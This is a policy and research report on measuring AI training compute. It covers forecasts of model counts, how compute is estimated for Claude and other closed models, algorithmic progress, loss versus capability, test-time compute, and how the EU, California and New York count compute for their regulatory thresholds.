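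In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 1e26. Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 1e25 by June 2025, so the count would have to more than triple in three and a half years to reach even the low end of the first range.

The projections are hard to check because Epoch AI's count includes only notable models with a compute estimate. When companies disclose less, the count falls even if they train just as many large models. In 2023, only 44 of the 70 notable new base models had an estimate. Epoch AI considered this a minor problem because its extrapolations with and without the missing models differed much less than its scenarios did. That was reasonable when the missing models were of all sizes, but it is less so now that many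 of them are the newest leading models.

The indirect evidence points to the lower half of the range. If the compute used in the largest training run had grown 4.6× a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 3e27 FLOP by September 2026, three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, one of the developers most likely to pass the threshold, says it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 1e26 FLOP.

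The count also depends on what Epoch AI treats as a model. Epoch AI counts only models that required a new training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one. A regulator that counted every released version would get a higher number. The gap is even larger for thresholds far below the compute used by the leading models, because Epoch AI excludes many smaller models as not notable enough. It knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 1e23 FLOP in 2025, but considered only 156 of them notable.

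### One developer and the whole world

Some forecasters use the growth of the world's computing capacity to predict how much a leading developer will have. These predictions can be too high or too low. In 2025 the world's capacity tripled, but OpenAI's grew about 4.5-fold by Epoch AI's median estimates. Applying the world's growth rate to OpenAI would have produced a forecast a third too low after one year.

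OpenAI's computing could grow faster than the world's because OpenAI started with a small share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the AI computing running at the end of 2025. The range comes mostly from uncertainty about how many chips were running. The three developers had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, which is 22% of the total if 16 million were running, or 30% if 12 million were. Their share of all the chips sold by then, including those waiting for installation, is only 18%. Adding the AI labs at Google and Meta probably still leaves the combined share below half.

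Dean expected this and modeled it separately. In his forecast, the world total grows 2.25× a year and the leading company's share of it grows 1.5×, so the company's computing grows 3.4×. He assumed that OpenAI was the leader and that it had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. A year of growth at 3.4× brings that to 1.56 million, only about 10% below Epoch AI's later median of 1.74 million.

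In 2026, Anthropic's compute spending is rising about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In May, Epoch AI's Josh You expected the two companies' computing capacity to grow roughly fourfold for another year, compared with about threefold for the world's. They are growing faster partly by outbidding other users of existing chips, as when Anthropic rented xAI's Colossus 1, which raised its own capacity without adding to the world's.

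But a company's share can't rise forever. You gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, passes 80% within five years and would reach 100% after 5.6. If the world's total grows only 2.5× a year, as recent sales suggest, they would reach 100% in 3.4 years. Estimates of how long the leading developers can keep up their current pace therefore depend heavily on whether forecasters use a 7-month trend or a 9-month one.

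They would have to slow down well before reaching 100%, since other companies also want chips. After that, they could quadruple their computing each year only if the whole industry did. You estimates that capital spending on AI would then have to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. It would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $4 trillion in 2029, or several percent of the world's economic output. He thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

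If growth slowed, a forecast based on OpenAI's growth from 2023 to 2025, when Epoch AI estimates its capacity rose about 17-fold, could be far too high for 2030. Progress could continue, because companies would still add chips each year, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could train new models with the computing they had.

### When twofold errors don't matter

Forecasters can answer many complaints about their data by pointing to how fast compute has grown. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3× a year since 2010, or more than 10 billion-fold in total, so an error of a factor of two is small by comparison. Suppose the estimates were twice too low in 2010 and are twice too high now. The true growth rate would then be 3.9× a year instead of 4.3×. A forecast four years ahead would be less than three times too high, including the error in today's level, over a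 period when compute was forecast to grow more than 300-fold.

An error in the level also matters less when compute grows quickly. If a forecast is double the true amount, compute will reach the predicted level one doubling time later. For notable models that is a delay of about six months, which is acceptable when the question is whether a certain scale of training is likely this decade.

The reply works best when the errors are random, because with enough models the overestimates and underestimates mostly average out. In their 2022 test, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues gave each model's estimate its own random error of up to a factor of two, so the test doesn't cover the case where most recent estimates are wrong in the same direction.

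Forecasts based on company accounts are less prone to drift, because companies report spending in dollars every quarter under much the same rules. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, in line with the group's earlier projection. Checking that projection required no guesses about number formats or utilization rates. It could still have failed if the companies had changed their plans, just as OpenAI's 2018 trend would have failed even with accurate data.

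Counting errors distort short trends much more than long ones. The 9-month doubling time for chip sales is based on only about two and a half years, in which sales grew roughly 10-fold, or 2.5× a year. If the estimates drifted by a factor of two in that time, true growth could be anywhere from 1.9× to 3.3× a year. The higher rate is a doubling every 7 months, so a twofold drift could hide the whole slowdown since 2023.

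Nvidia's Rubin GPU could soon cause a drift of that size. Epoch AI's old 16-bit rule counts one Rubin as 4.0 H100s, and its 8-bit rule counts it as 8.8. A Blackwell GPU counts as 2.5 under both rules. If Rubins replace Blackwells in Nvidia's sales over two years, and those sales grow 2.5× a year by the 16-bit rule, they will grow about 3.7× a year by the 8-bit rule.

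## How well does training compute indicate what a model can do?

Training compute is a fairly good guide to ability when models share a design and were built around the same time. It is much less useful for ranking the leading models of 2026, because outsiders rarely know how much compute their training used, and many recent gains came from better methods, reinforcement learning or letting a model work longer on each task. Anthropic's Claude models are an example of both problems, and the company has twice told outsiders that they were overestimating its compute.

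### From a price to a FLOP total

Outsiders could estimate the training compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Dario Amodei's remark that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. They had to decide what that meant and then guess the rental price, the utilization and the number format. One reconstruction from early 2025 assumed that Anthropic had used H100s and tried two sets of guesses:

| | Low case | High case |
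|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | $40 million | $80 million |
| Rent for an H100-hour | $4 | $2 |
| H100-hours | 10 million | 40 million |
| Peak FLOP/s | 989 trillion (BF16) | 1,979 trillion (FP8) |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% |
| Training compute | 1.1e25 FLOP | 1.4e26 FLOP |

In the low case, 10 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 30% gives 1.1e25 FLOP. Each of the four guesses differs by at most a factor of two between the cases, but together they change the total 13-fold. The reconstruction's best guess was 4e25, about halfway between the low and high totals on a logarithmic scale.

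The high case is optimistic because it assumes 50% utilization in FP8. DeepSeek reached about 17% of peak FP8 throughput when it trained V3. At that rate, even 40 million H100-hours would have yielded 4.8e25 FLOP.

Anthropic's first correction, in March 2025, concerned the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had described it as a 1e26-class model. He then added a note, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, saying Anthropic had told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. The price was as vague as Amodei's, so the correction ruled out the top of the range but left nearly a factor of ten of uncertainty below it.

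A second, broader correction came on December 4, when Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the state of the art. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 research that linked compute to performance. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same point online that day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their figures.

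Outsiders still don't know which models fall under the limit. "Most" refers to the number of releases, and Anthropic releases both small and large models. Outsiders also don't know the number format, so the same total could correspond to quite different amounts of hardware.

People soon repeated the claim in a looser form. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum that many AI researchers read, backslashN (2026) wrote that Anthropic's "frontier models, for the most part" had used no more than 1e26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates there, replied that the claim covered most of the Claude models released in 2026. He thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could easily have used more, and that Opus 5.5 probably did. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning.

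Nesov also revised his own estimate for the Opus 4 series. The token totals in this table follow from his other figures:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0e26 FLOP | 7.3e25 FLOP |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Hardware | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

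He cut his compute estimate by a factor of four but only halved his hardware estimate, because he now thinks Anthropic trained in the slower format. At 40% utilization, training would have taken about three months under either set of estimates.

Nesov also had to change an assumption unrelated to training. He had estimated the models' size partly from Anthropic's prices and probable profit. A smaller model would be cheaper to run, so to keep the profit plausible he lowered his guess for how efficiently Anthropic's chips run it, from 60–70% to about 40%. A different combination of size, data and efficiency could fit the new limit equally well, so Anthropic's disclosure is compatible with the revised estimate but doesn't confirm it.

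### When test scores stand in for compute

If a developer discloses neither its hardware nor the size of its model, Epoch AI can estimate the training compute from benchmark scores. It collects models with known compute and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses the curves to find how much compute would normally produce the scores of the model whose compute is unknown. To check the result, it leaves out some of the scores and sees whether the answer still looks reasonable. It may also combine the result with other evidence, such as how many chips the developer had.

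These estimates can mislead when they are used to study how well compute predicts scores. Suppose that models trained with 1e24, 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP score 40%, 60% and 80% on a test. A closed model also scores 80%, but its developer has better methods and used only 2e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's method would put its compute at 1e26 FLOP, five times the true figure. A chart using that estimate would place the model exactly on the line through the others, when it should be well above the line because a typical model trained with 2e25 FLOP would score about 66%.

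Some training compute figures are estimated from benchmark scores. An analysis that includes them partly compares benchmark scores with themselves, which makes the link between compute and scores look stronger than it is. Epoch AI therefore warns researchers to exclude these estimates when analyzing that link, and its database has a field that shows which estimation method it used for each model, so researchers can filter them out.

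Epoch AI tries to limit the error by fitting the curves to models about as efficient as the one it is estimating. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only models that were at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But outsiders can't know how efficiently a closed developer trains its models. If Anthropic is right that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, this method will overestimate Claude's compute. It will also tend to overestimate the compute of any model that improved through unusually good reinforcement learning, because a higher score on the curve always corresponds to more compute.

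This may be one reason public estimates for Claude were too high. It can't be the only one, since Nesov worked from prices and hardware and still later cut his estimate by a factor of four.

### Progress in methods is what compute doesn't explain

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute. Researchers usually can't observe it directly when they compare models from different companies, so they estimate how much the models improved, subtract the improvement they would expect from the extra compute, and attribute the rest to better methods and data. Overestimating compute growth therefore leads them to underestimate algorithmic progress.

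Suppose a developer releases two models, two years apart. To match the new one with the old methods, it would have needed 100 times the old model's compute. Outsiders think that the new model took 10 times as much compute as the old one, but they have overestimated the new model by a factor of four:

| | Outsiders' estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Total improvement, as an increase in compute | 100× | 100× |
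| Growth in training compute | 10× | 2.5× |
| Left for better methods | 10× | 40× |
| Better methods, per year | 3.2× | 6.3× |

The outsiders would report about half the true annual rate of progress in methods, only because they overestimated the new model's compute but not the old model's. If they had overestimated both by a factor of four, they would have got the growth in compute right, and so the progress in methods too. If they had estimated the new model's compute from a benchmark curve for older models, they would have concluded that compute grew 100-fold and that methods hadn't improved at all.

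The best-known recent estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), is that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 1e26 FLOP in December 2024 would take 1.7e25 a year later and 2.8e24 after two years, slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3. A FLOP total therefore indicates little about what a model can do unless the training date is also known. If two models were each trained with 1e26 FLOP, two years apart, the newer one would perform as if it had been trained with the older methods and 36 times the compute.

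Ho and colleagues avoid the circularity in the first part of their work. They place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using only test results:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope describes how quickly scores rise from there. By fitting 1,324 scores at once, Ho and colleagues can compare models with no benchmark in common. This step doesn't require compute figures, but measuring efficiency does, so errors in those figures can affect the efficiency estimates.

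Kaplan's remark is about models that came out after the sixfold estimate was published, so it doesn't show that the estimate is too low. But repeating the calculation with 2026 models and the usual public estimates for Claude would probably underestimate recent progress.

Even accurate compute figures wouldn't completely separate the effects of compute from those of methods, because some methods work better in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 1e20 FLOP, but 4 times as efficient in a run of 1e25 FLOP. A researcher who tested the design on small models would see a minor improvement, while one who compared large models would credit the design with a fourfold gain that also depends on using much more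 compute.

Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, guesses that AI companies measure their own progress every few months, and that their training runs don't grow enough in that time for this problem to matter much. The problem is worse for outsiders who compare models from several years apart.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pretraining loss, which developers also express as perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, so lower is better. Before reasoning models became common, loss looked like a better guide to ability than compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposed using loss in place of model size or training compute, because models with the same loss performed alike even if they differed in size and amount of training data. A developer with better methods can reach a lower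 loss with the same compute, so loss can reflect better methods when a FLOP total doesn't.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should adopt it as a shared measure of progress. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he sees most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Kaplan answered with Anthropic's figures. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's post, lists these values:

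| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Claude 3.6 is the popular name for the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The two companies' loss values aren't comparable, because loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

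Claude gained 10.5 points over three versions with no change in loss. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the OpenAI models, clearly below o3's, but scored 12 points lower than o3. OpenAI had improved GPT-4.5 mostly by making it larger, whereas it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering.

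The table contains no compute figures, and two models with equal loss may have taken different amounts of pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so Claude 3.7's total could be well above 3.5's. But the gains can't have come from better pretraining, because that would have lowered the loss.

Anthropic has a stake in this comparison, since Kaplan was arguing against using loss alone to limit AI development. It also tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public ones. The scale that Ho and colleagues built independently a year earlier nevertheless shows much the same pattern:

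| Model | Capability score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 |
| o1 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 2.51 |

The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale. Claude gained 0.41 in the eight months from June 2024 to February 2025, or about nine months of progress at that rate. Anthropic therefore kept pace with the field over that period without improving Claude's loss.

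OpenAI's record is similar over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, apart from GPT-4.5, came from post-training and reasoning. He also notes that the data may be unreliable, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for it, and because the test text was fairly small.

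Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The drop of 0.143 in OpenAI's loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would take six and a half years at the old rate and 11 months at the new one.

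Outsiders would need to know how much training compute OpenAI used to tell how much of its progress came from larger runs and how much from better methods. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. On this account, OpenAI could also use chips it hadn't been able to use well before, and gw sees no sudden jump in the quality of the research. The author doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the default explanation.

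If gw is right, estimating algorithmic progress from only the latest models would be badly misleading. Suppose researchers improve efficiency sixfold a year, but no large pretraining run uses their work for two years. The next model will then be 36 times as efficient as its predecessor. An analyst who looked only at the few months between the two releases would attribute two years of progress to those months.

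Even then, according to 机器之心, the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of ability, did not accelerate nearly as much as the fall in loss did. Among Anthropic's 2026 models, lower loss also didn't always come with a higher index score. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5, released in September (0.238 against 0.243), but a slightly lower index score (175.8 against 177.4). Anthropic may have done less post-training on the internal model.

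### The same model with a larger budget

A model's measured ability also depends on its test-time compute, the amount of computing it may use on each task. Developers and testers usually limit this by setting a maximum number of tokens. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On mathematics and academic questions, limits of up to 5 million tokens improved results by about 22%.

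The effect on hacking tasks was larger. AISI rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured as the time a skilled person would need. Allowing the best models 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, with no further training, raised that length from about 2 hours to about 14.

One reason is that longer tasks need more tokens even when everything goes well. In AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

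A model's training compute doesn't include this extra work, and including it would hardly change the total. At two operations per active parameter per token, processing 50 million tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters takes roughly 1e19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of a 1e26 FLOP training run.

The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. AISI found that newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. For models from the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An analyst who compares an old score from a small budget with a new score from a large one could easily mistake the extra test-time compute for better training methods. Ho and colleagues' score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, comes from a version that could use 64,000 tokens to think before it answered.

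More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it wrote. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, so a higher average doesn't mean a model is better at everything.

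It is hard to say how much of the progress since 2024 came from test-time compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that within the same few months, models began to write out their reasoning, developers did more reinforcement learning, and users gave models more compute per task. Progress didn't accelerate on one of the four measures Epoch AI examined, which was based on a coding test that gives a model just five attempts and no outside tools, so models had less opportunity to benefit from working longer.

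Test-time compute may also explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 while the capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item, reports METR researchers' hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. AISI's results make this plausible, because an index that includes tests allowing little test-time compute could miss much of what the newest models gained.

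### Research compute and training compute

In the same post, Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to 机器之心, he also thinks a developer might stay at the front of the field without ever using more than 1e26 FLOP in a single run, even if it didn't hold back its research. The two views are compatible because most research compute goes to work other than final training runs.

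Anthropic spends far more on computing than one large training run would cost. A run of 1e26 FLOP, at 40% utilization in BF16, would take 70 million H100-hours and cost $140 million at $2 an hour. By You's estimate, the company spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. One such run would have used 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest went to serving customers, but Anthropic could still have afforded dozens of runs of this size and many smaller experiments.

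Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to separate the contribution of research compute from that of the researchers. He uses this formula as an example:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labor includes work by AI systems as well as by people. If a company quadruples only its labor, progress is only 2.1 times as fast, because researchers have more ideas than they can test. Quadrupling only compute makes progress 1.9 times as fast, and quadrupling both makes it four times as fast.

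METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the growth in research compute, and that this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula used. If he is right, a company's research compute helps predict how quickly its methods will improve, even when its training runs stay the same size. McCandlish expects progress to speed up in any case as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

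At any given time, the compute used for a single training run still limits what the model can do. Nesov gives an example in which Fable 5 took 3e26 FLOP and new methods have since made training three times as efficient. Another developer with the same methods would then need 1e26 FLOP to match it, so one that could use only 1e25 would have to wait for further efficiency gains. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, that developer could catch up just under two years after Fable 5 was trained. By then Anthropic would probably have moved on to its next larger model, which Nesov expects to take about 1.5e27 FLOP.

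## What reporting rules would make the figures comparable?

Regulators have had to define training compute. The European Union's guidelines settle most questions about scope and method, while US state laws settle only a few. Neither requires developers to publish their totals, so outsiders still have to compare figures calculated under different rules or none.

### How the EU counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model for dangers, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the operations. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

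As a general rule, developers should count all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities:

| Counts | Doesn't have to count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Experiments that only teach the staff something |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
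| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model that this one learns from |
| | Training reward models, which score the model's attempts |
| | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| | Recalculating discarded results to save memory |

Under the EU's rules, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Counting that compute can push a model over the EU threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9e24 FLOP, partly on private text generated by another model with 100 billion active parameters. Generating 10 trillion tokens takes 2 × 100e9 × 10e12 = 2e24 FLOP, which brings the EU total to 1.1e25. According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI defines training compute in its database as pretraining plus fine-tuning, so it could correctly list the same model at 9e24.

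The rule on distillation, which means training a model on a larger model's output, instead leaves some compute out of the count. A company could use 1e27 FLOP to train a large model, train a small one on its private output, and still keep the small model's count below 1e25 FLOP. The company would have to count the compute used to generate that output, but not the compute used to train the large model.

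Developers may count operations or estimate them from accelerator-hours, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. That is much stricter than Epoch AI's best confidence band, which allows a factor of three either way, but developers know their own inputs. A developer could still report a total below the threshold when the true total is above it, since a report of 9e24 FLOP is within the margin even if the true total is 1.17e25. Operations in all number formats count equally, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training doesn't change the total.

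A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training begins. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes the method.

One example in the guidelines shows how far off an estimate can be when it relies on a guess at utilization. The example is an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters that used 370,000 H100-hours. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission gets 6.5e23 FLOP. The hours match those on Meta's model card for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens. The short formula gives only 6.6e22 FLOP for those figures, a tenth as much. The two results fall on opposite sides of 1e23, the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model. Some of the hours may have gone to work that the formula leaves out, but a tenfold gap is far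 outside the 30% margin.

The guidelines also give the short formula in terms of total parameters, because it is meant only for models that use every parameter on every token. Applying it to Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, would give 7.2e25 FLOP instead of 3.3e24 and wrongly put the model over the EU threshold.

If one company trains another company's model further, it usually takes on the developer's duties only when it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3e24 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Llama-SEA-LION's further training used about a ninetieth of Meta's accelerator-hours, so it would be well below the one-third limit.

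### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the first training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by moving work from pretraining to a later stage. But the law doesn't list exclusions, as the EU does, or specify an estimation method or an allowed margin of error.

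According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. Some of the duties apply only to that model, not to the developer's smaller ones. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

New York's legislature started with a different definition in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million. The act covered models distilled from such a model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, so developers can probably use one count for both states. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

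The Commission can adjust the EU threshold without a new act of parliament, but California's legislature would have to amend SB 53. An earlier draft of the bill let the Attorney General adjust one of the definitions by regulation. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of that power among the changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents.

California may soon rely less on its 1e26 threshold. In November 2026, the state published recommendations for independent testing at every stage of development, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state should set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". These are proposals, and the threshold remains in force.

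### Testing the rules on Grok 4

xAI's Grok 4 had an unusually large reinforcement learning stage. At the launch in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which that stage used about as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI's estimate for the model is about 5e26 FLOP, so an even split would give 2.5e26 for each stage.

The developer may train on only some of the attempts that the model generates in this stage. If the model generates four attempts of equal length for each one used in training, generation takes 8 operations (4 × 2) for every 6 that training takes. Someone who counts only the training would include 43% of the stage's operations.

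| What the total includes | Grok 4 | A model with a quarter of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 2.5e26 | 6e25 |
| Pretraining, plus training on selected attempts | 3.6e26 | 9e25 |
| Pretraining and all of reinforcement learning | 5e26 | 1.25e26 |

Grok 4 is above the EU, California and New York thresholds however its developer counts. The smaller model is above the EU threshold in every row, but above 1e26 only if the developer includes everything. The EU's rule on discarded samples suggests that unused attempts count. California's wording also suggests this, because it includes reinforcement learning without exceptions, but it doesn't mention discarded attempts, so a developer with a model like this one could argue that it was exempt.

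### Is a compute threshold still useful?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a detailed case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they can calculate the compute before the model exists and can be tested. Outsiders can check the figure against hardware and accelerator-hours. Developers can't easily avoid the threshold, because using less compute usually means a weaker model. Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute as a first filter for models that deserve closer examination, and they expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures.

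The main objection is that this link between compute and ability keeps changing. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer needs only a tenth as much compute for the same result after about 15 months, and California's law is already 14 months old. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its act, whereas developers now gain much of their progress from distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The EU and California both count at least some of the compute used for that work, but not test-time compute, even though a larger token budget can greatly improve a trained model's results.

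In December 2026, Anthropic stated that it had trained most of the year's Claude models with less than 1e26 FLOP. This seriously weakens the claim that a developer at the frontier can't avoid the threshold, because some of those models advanced the state of the art and Anthropic didn't need to hold them back to keep them under 1e26. It doesn't weaken the claim that developers can measure compute before release, since Anthropic evidently knows which of its models are below the threshold.

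Critics see the statement as direct evidence that efficiency gains have caught up with the law. It reveals little about test-time compute because it concerns only training. Anthropic may also still be subject to California's rules, which cover the company if even one of its largest models is above 1e26.

Anthropic itself concludes that the threshold should be lower. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish said the company had called 1e26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and has recommended 1e25 for large developers since June. He said relying only on the higher threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most developers because it believes it trains more efficiently.

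A tenfold cut in the compute threshold would offset only about 15 months of efficiency gains, so lawmakers would have to repeat it or let a regulator do so. The lower threshold would also cover many more models, though California's revenue test would spare small companies the heaviest duties.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, but these could miss gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out.

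The EU handles exceptions more practically. The Commission can designate a model below 1e25 FLOP as a systemic risk because of its abilities or impact. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission then considers test scores as well as how far the compute exceeds the threshold. The EU can therefore use a simple number early on without relying on it for the final decision.

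Lower compute requirements are a bigger problem for international agreements that would monitor large clusters of chips. backslashN argues that such plans assume unmonitored clusters are too small to train dangerous models. A month-long run of 1e26 FLOP needs about 100,000 H100s, but a run of 1e25 FLOP needs only 10,000, so inspectors would have to find much smaller sites. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute dangerous abilities require, which nobody outside AI companies knows well.

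### Reporting how a company divides its compute

A threshold requires only one total for each model. Some newer proposals would have companies report all their computing and what they use it for, including the experiments that a training total leaves out.

Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier set out seven principles for counting cost and compute in "Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting" (2025). They wanted rules that are hard to game, don't discourage safety work, and apply consistently across companies and jurisdictions. The EU's guidelines partly meet the second aim. A developer just below the threshold can run any number of safety tests without crossing it, but extra training to make the model safer counts toward the total.

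In September 2026, Anthropic published a breakdown of its own research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports two estimates for July 13 to 20:

- Safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute.
- Work driven by AI used about 12%.

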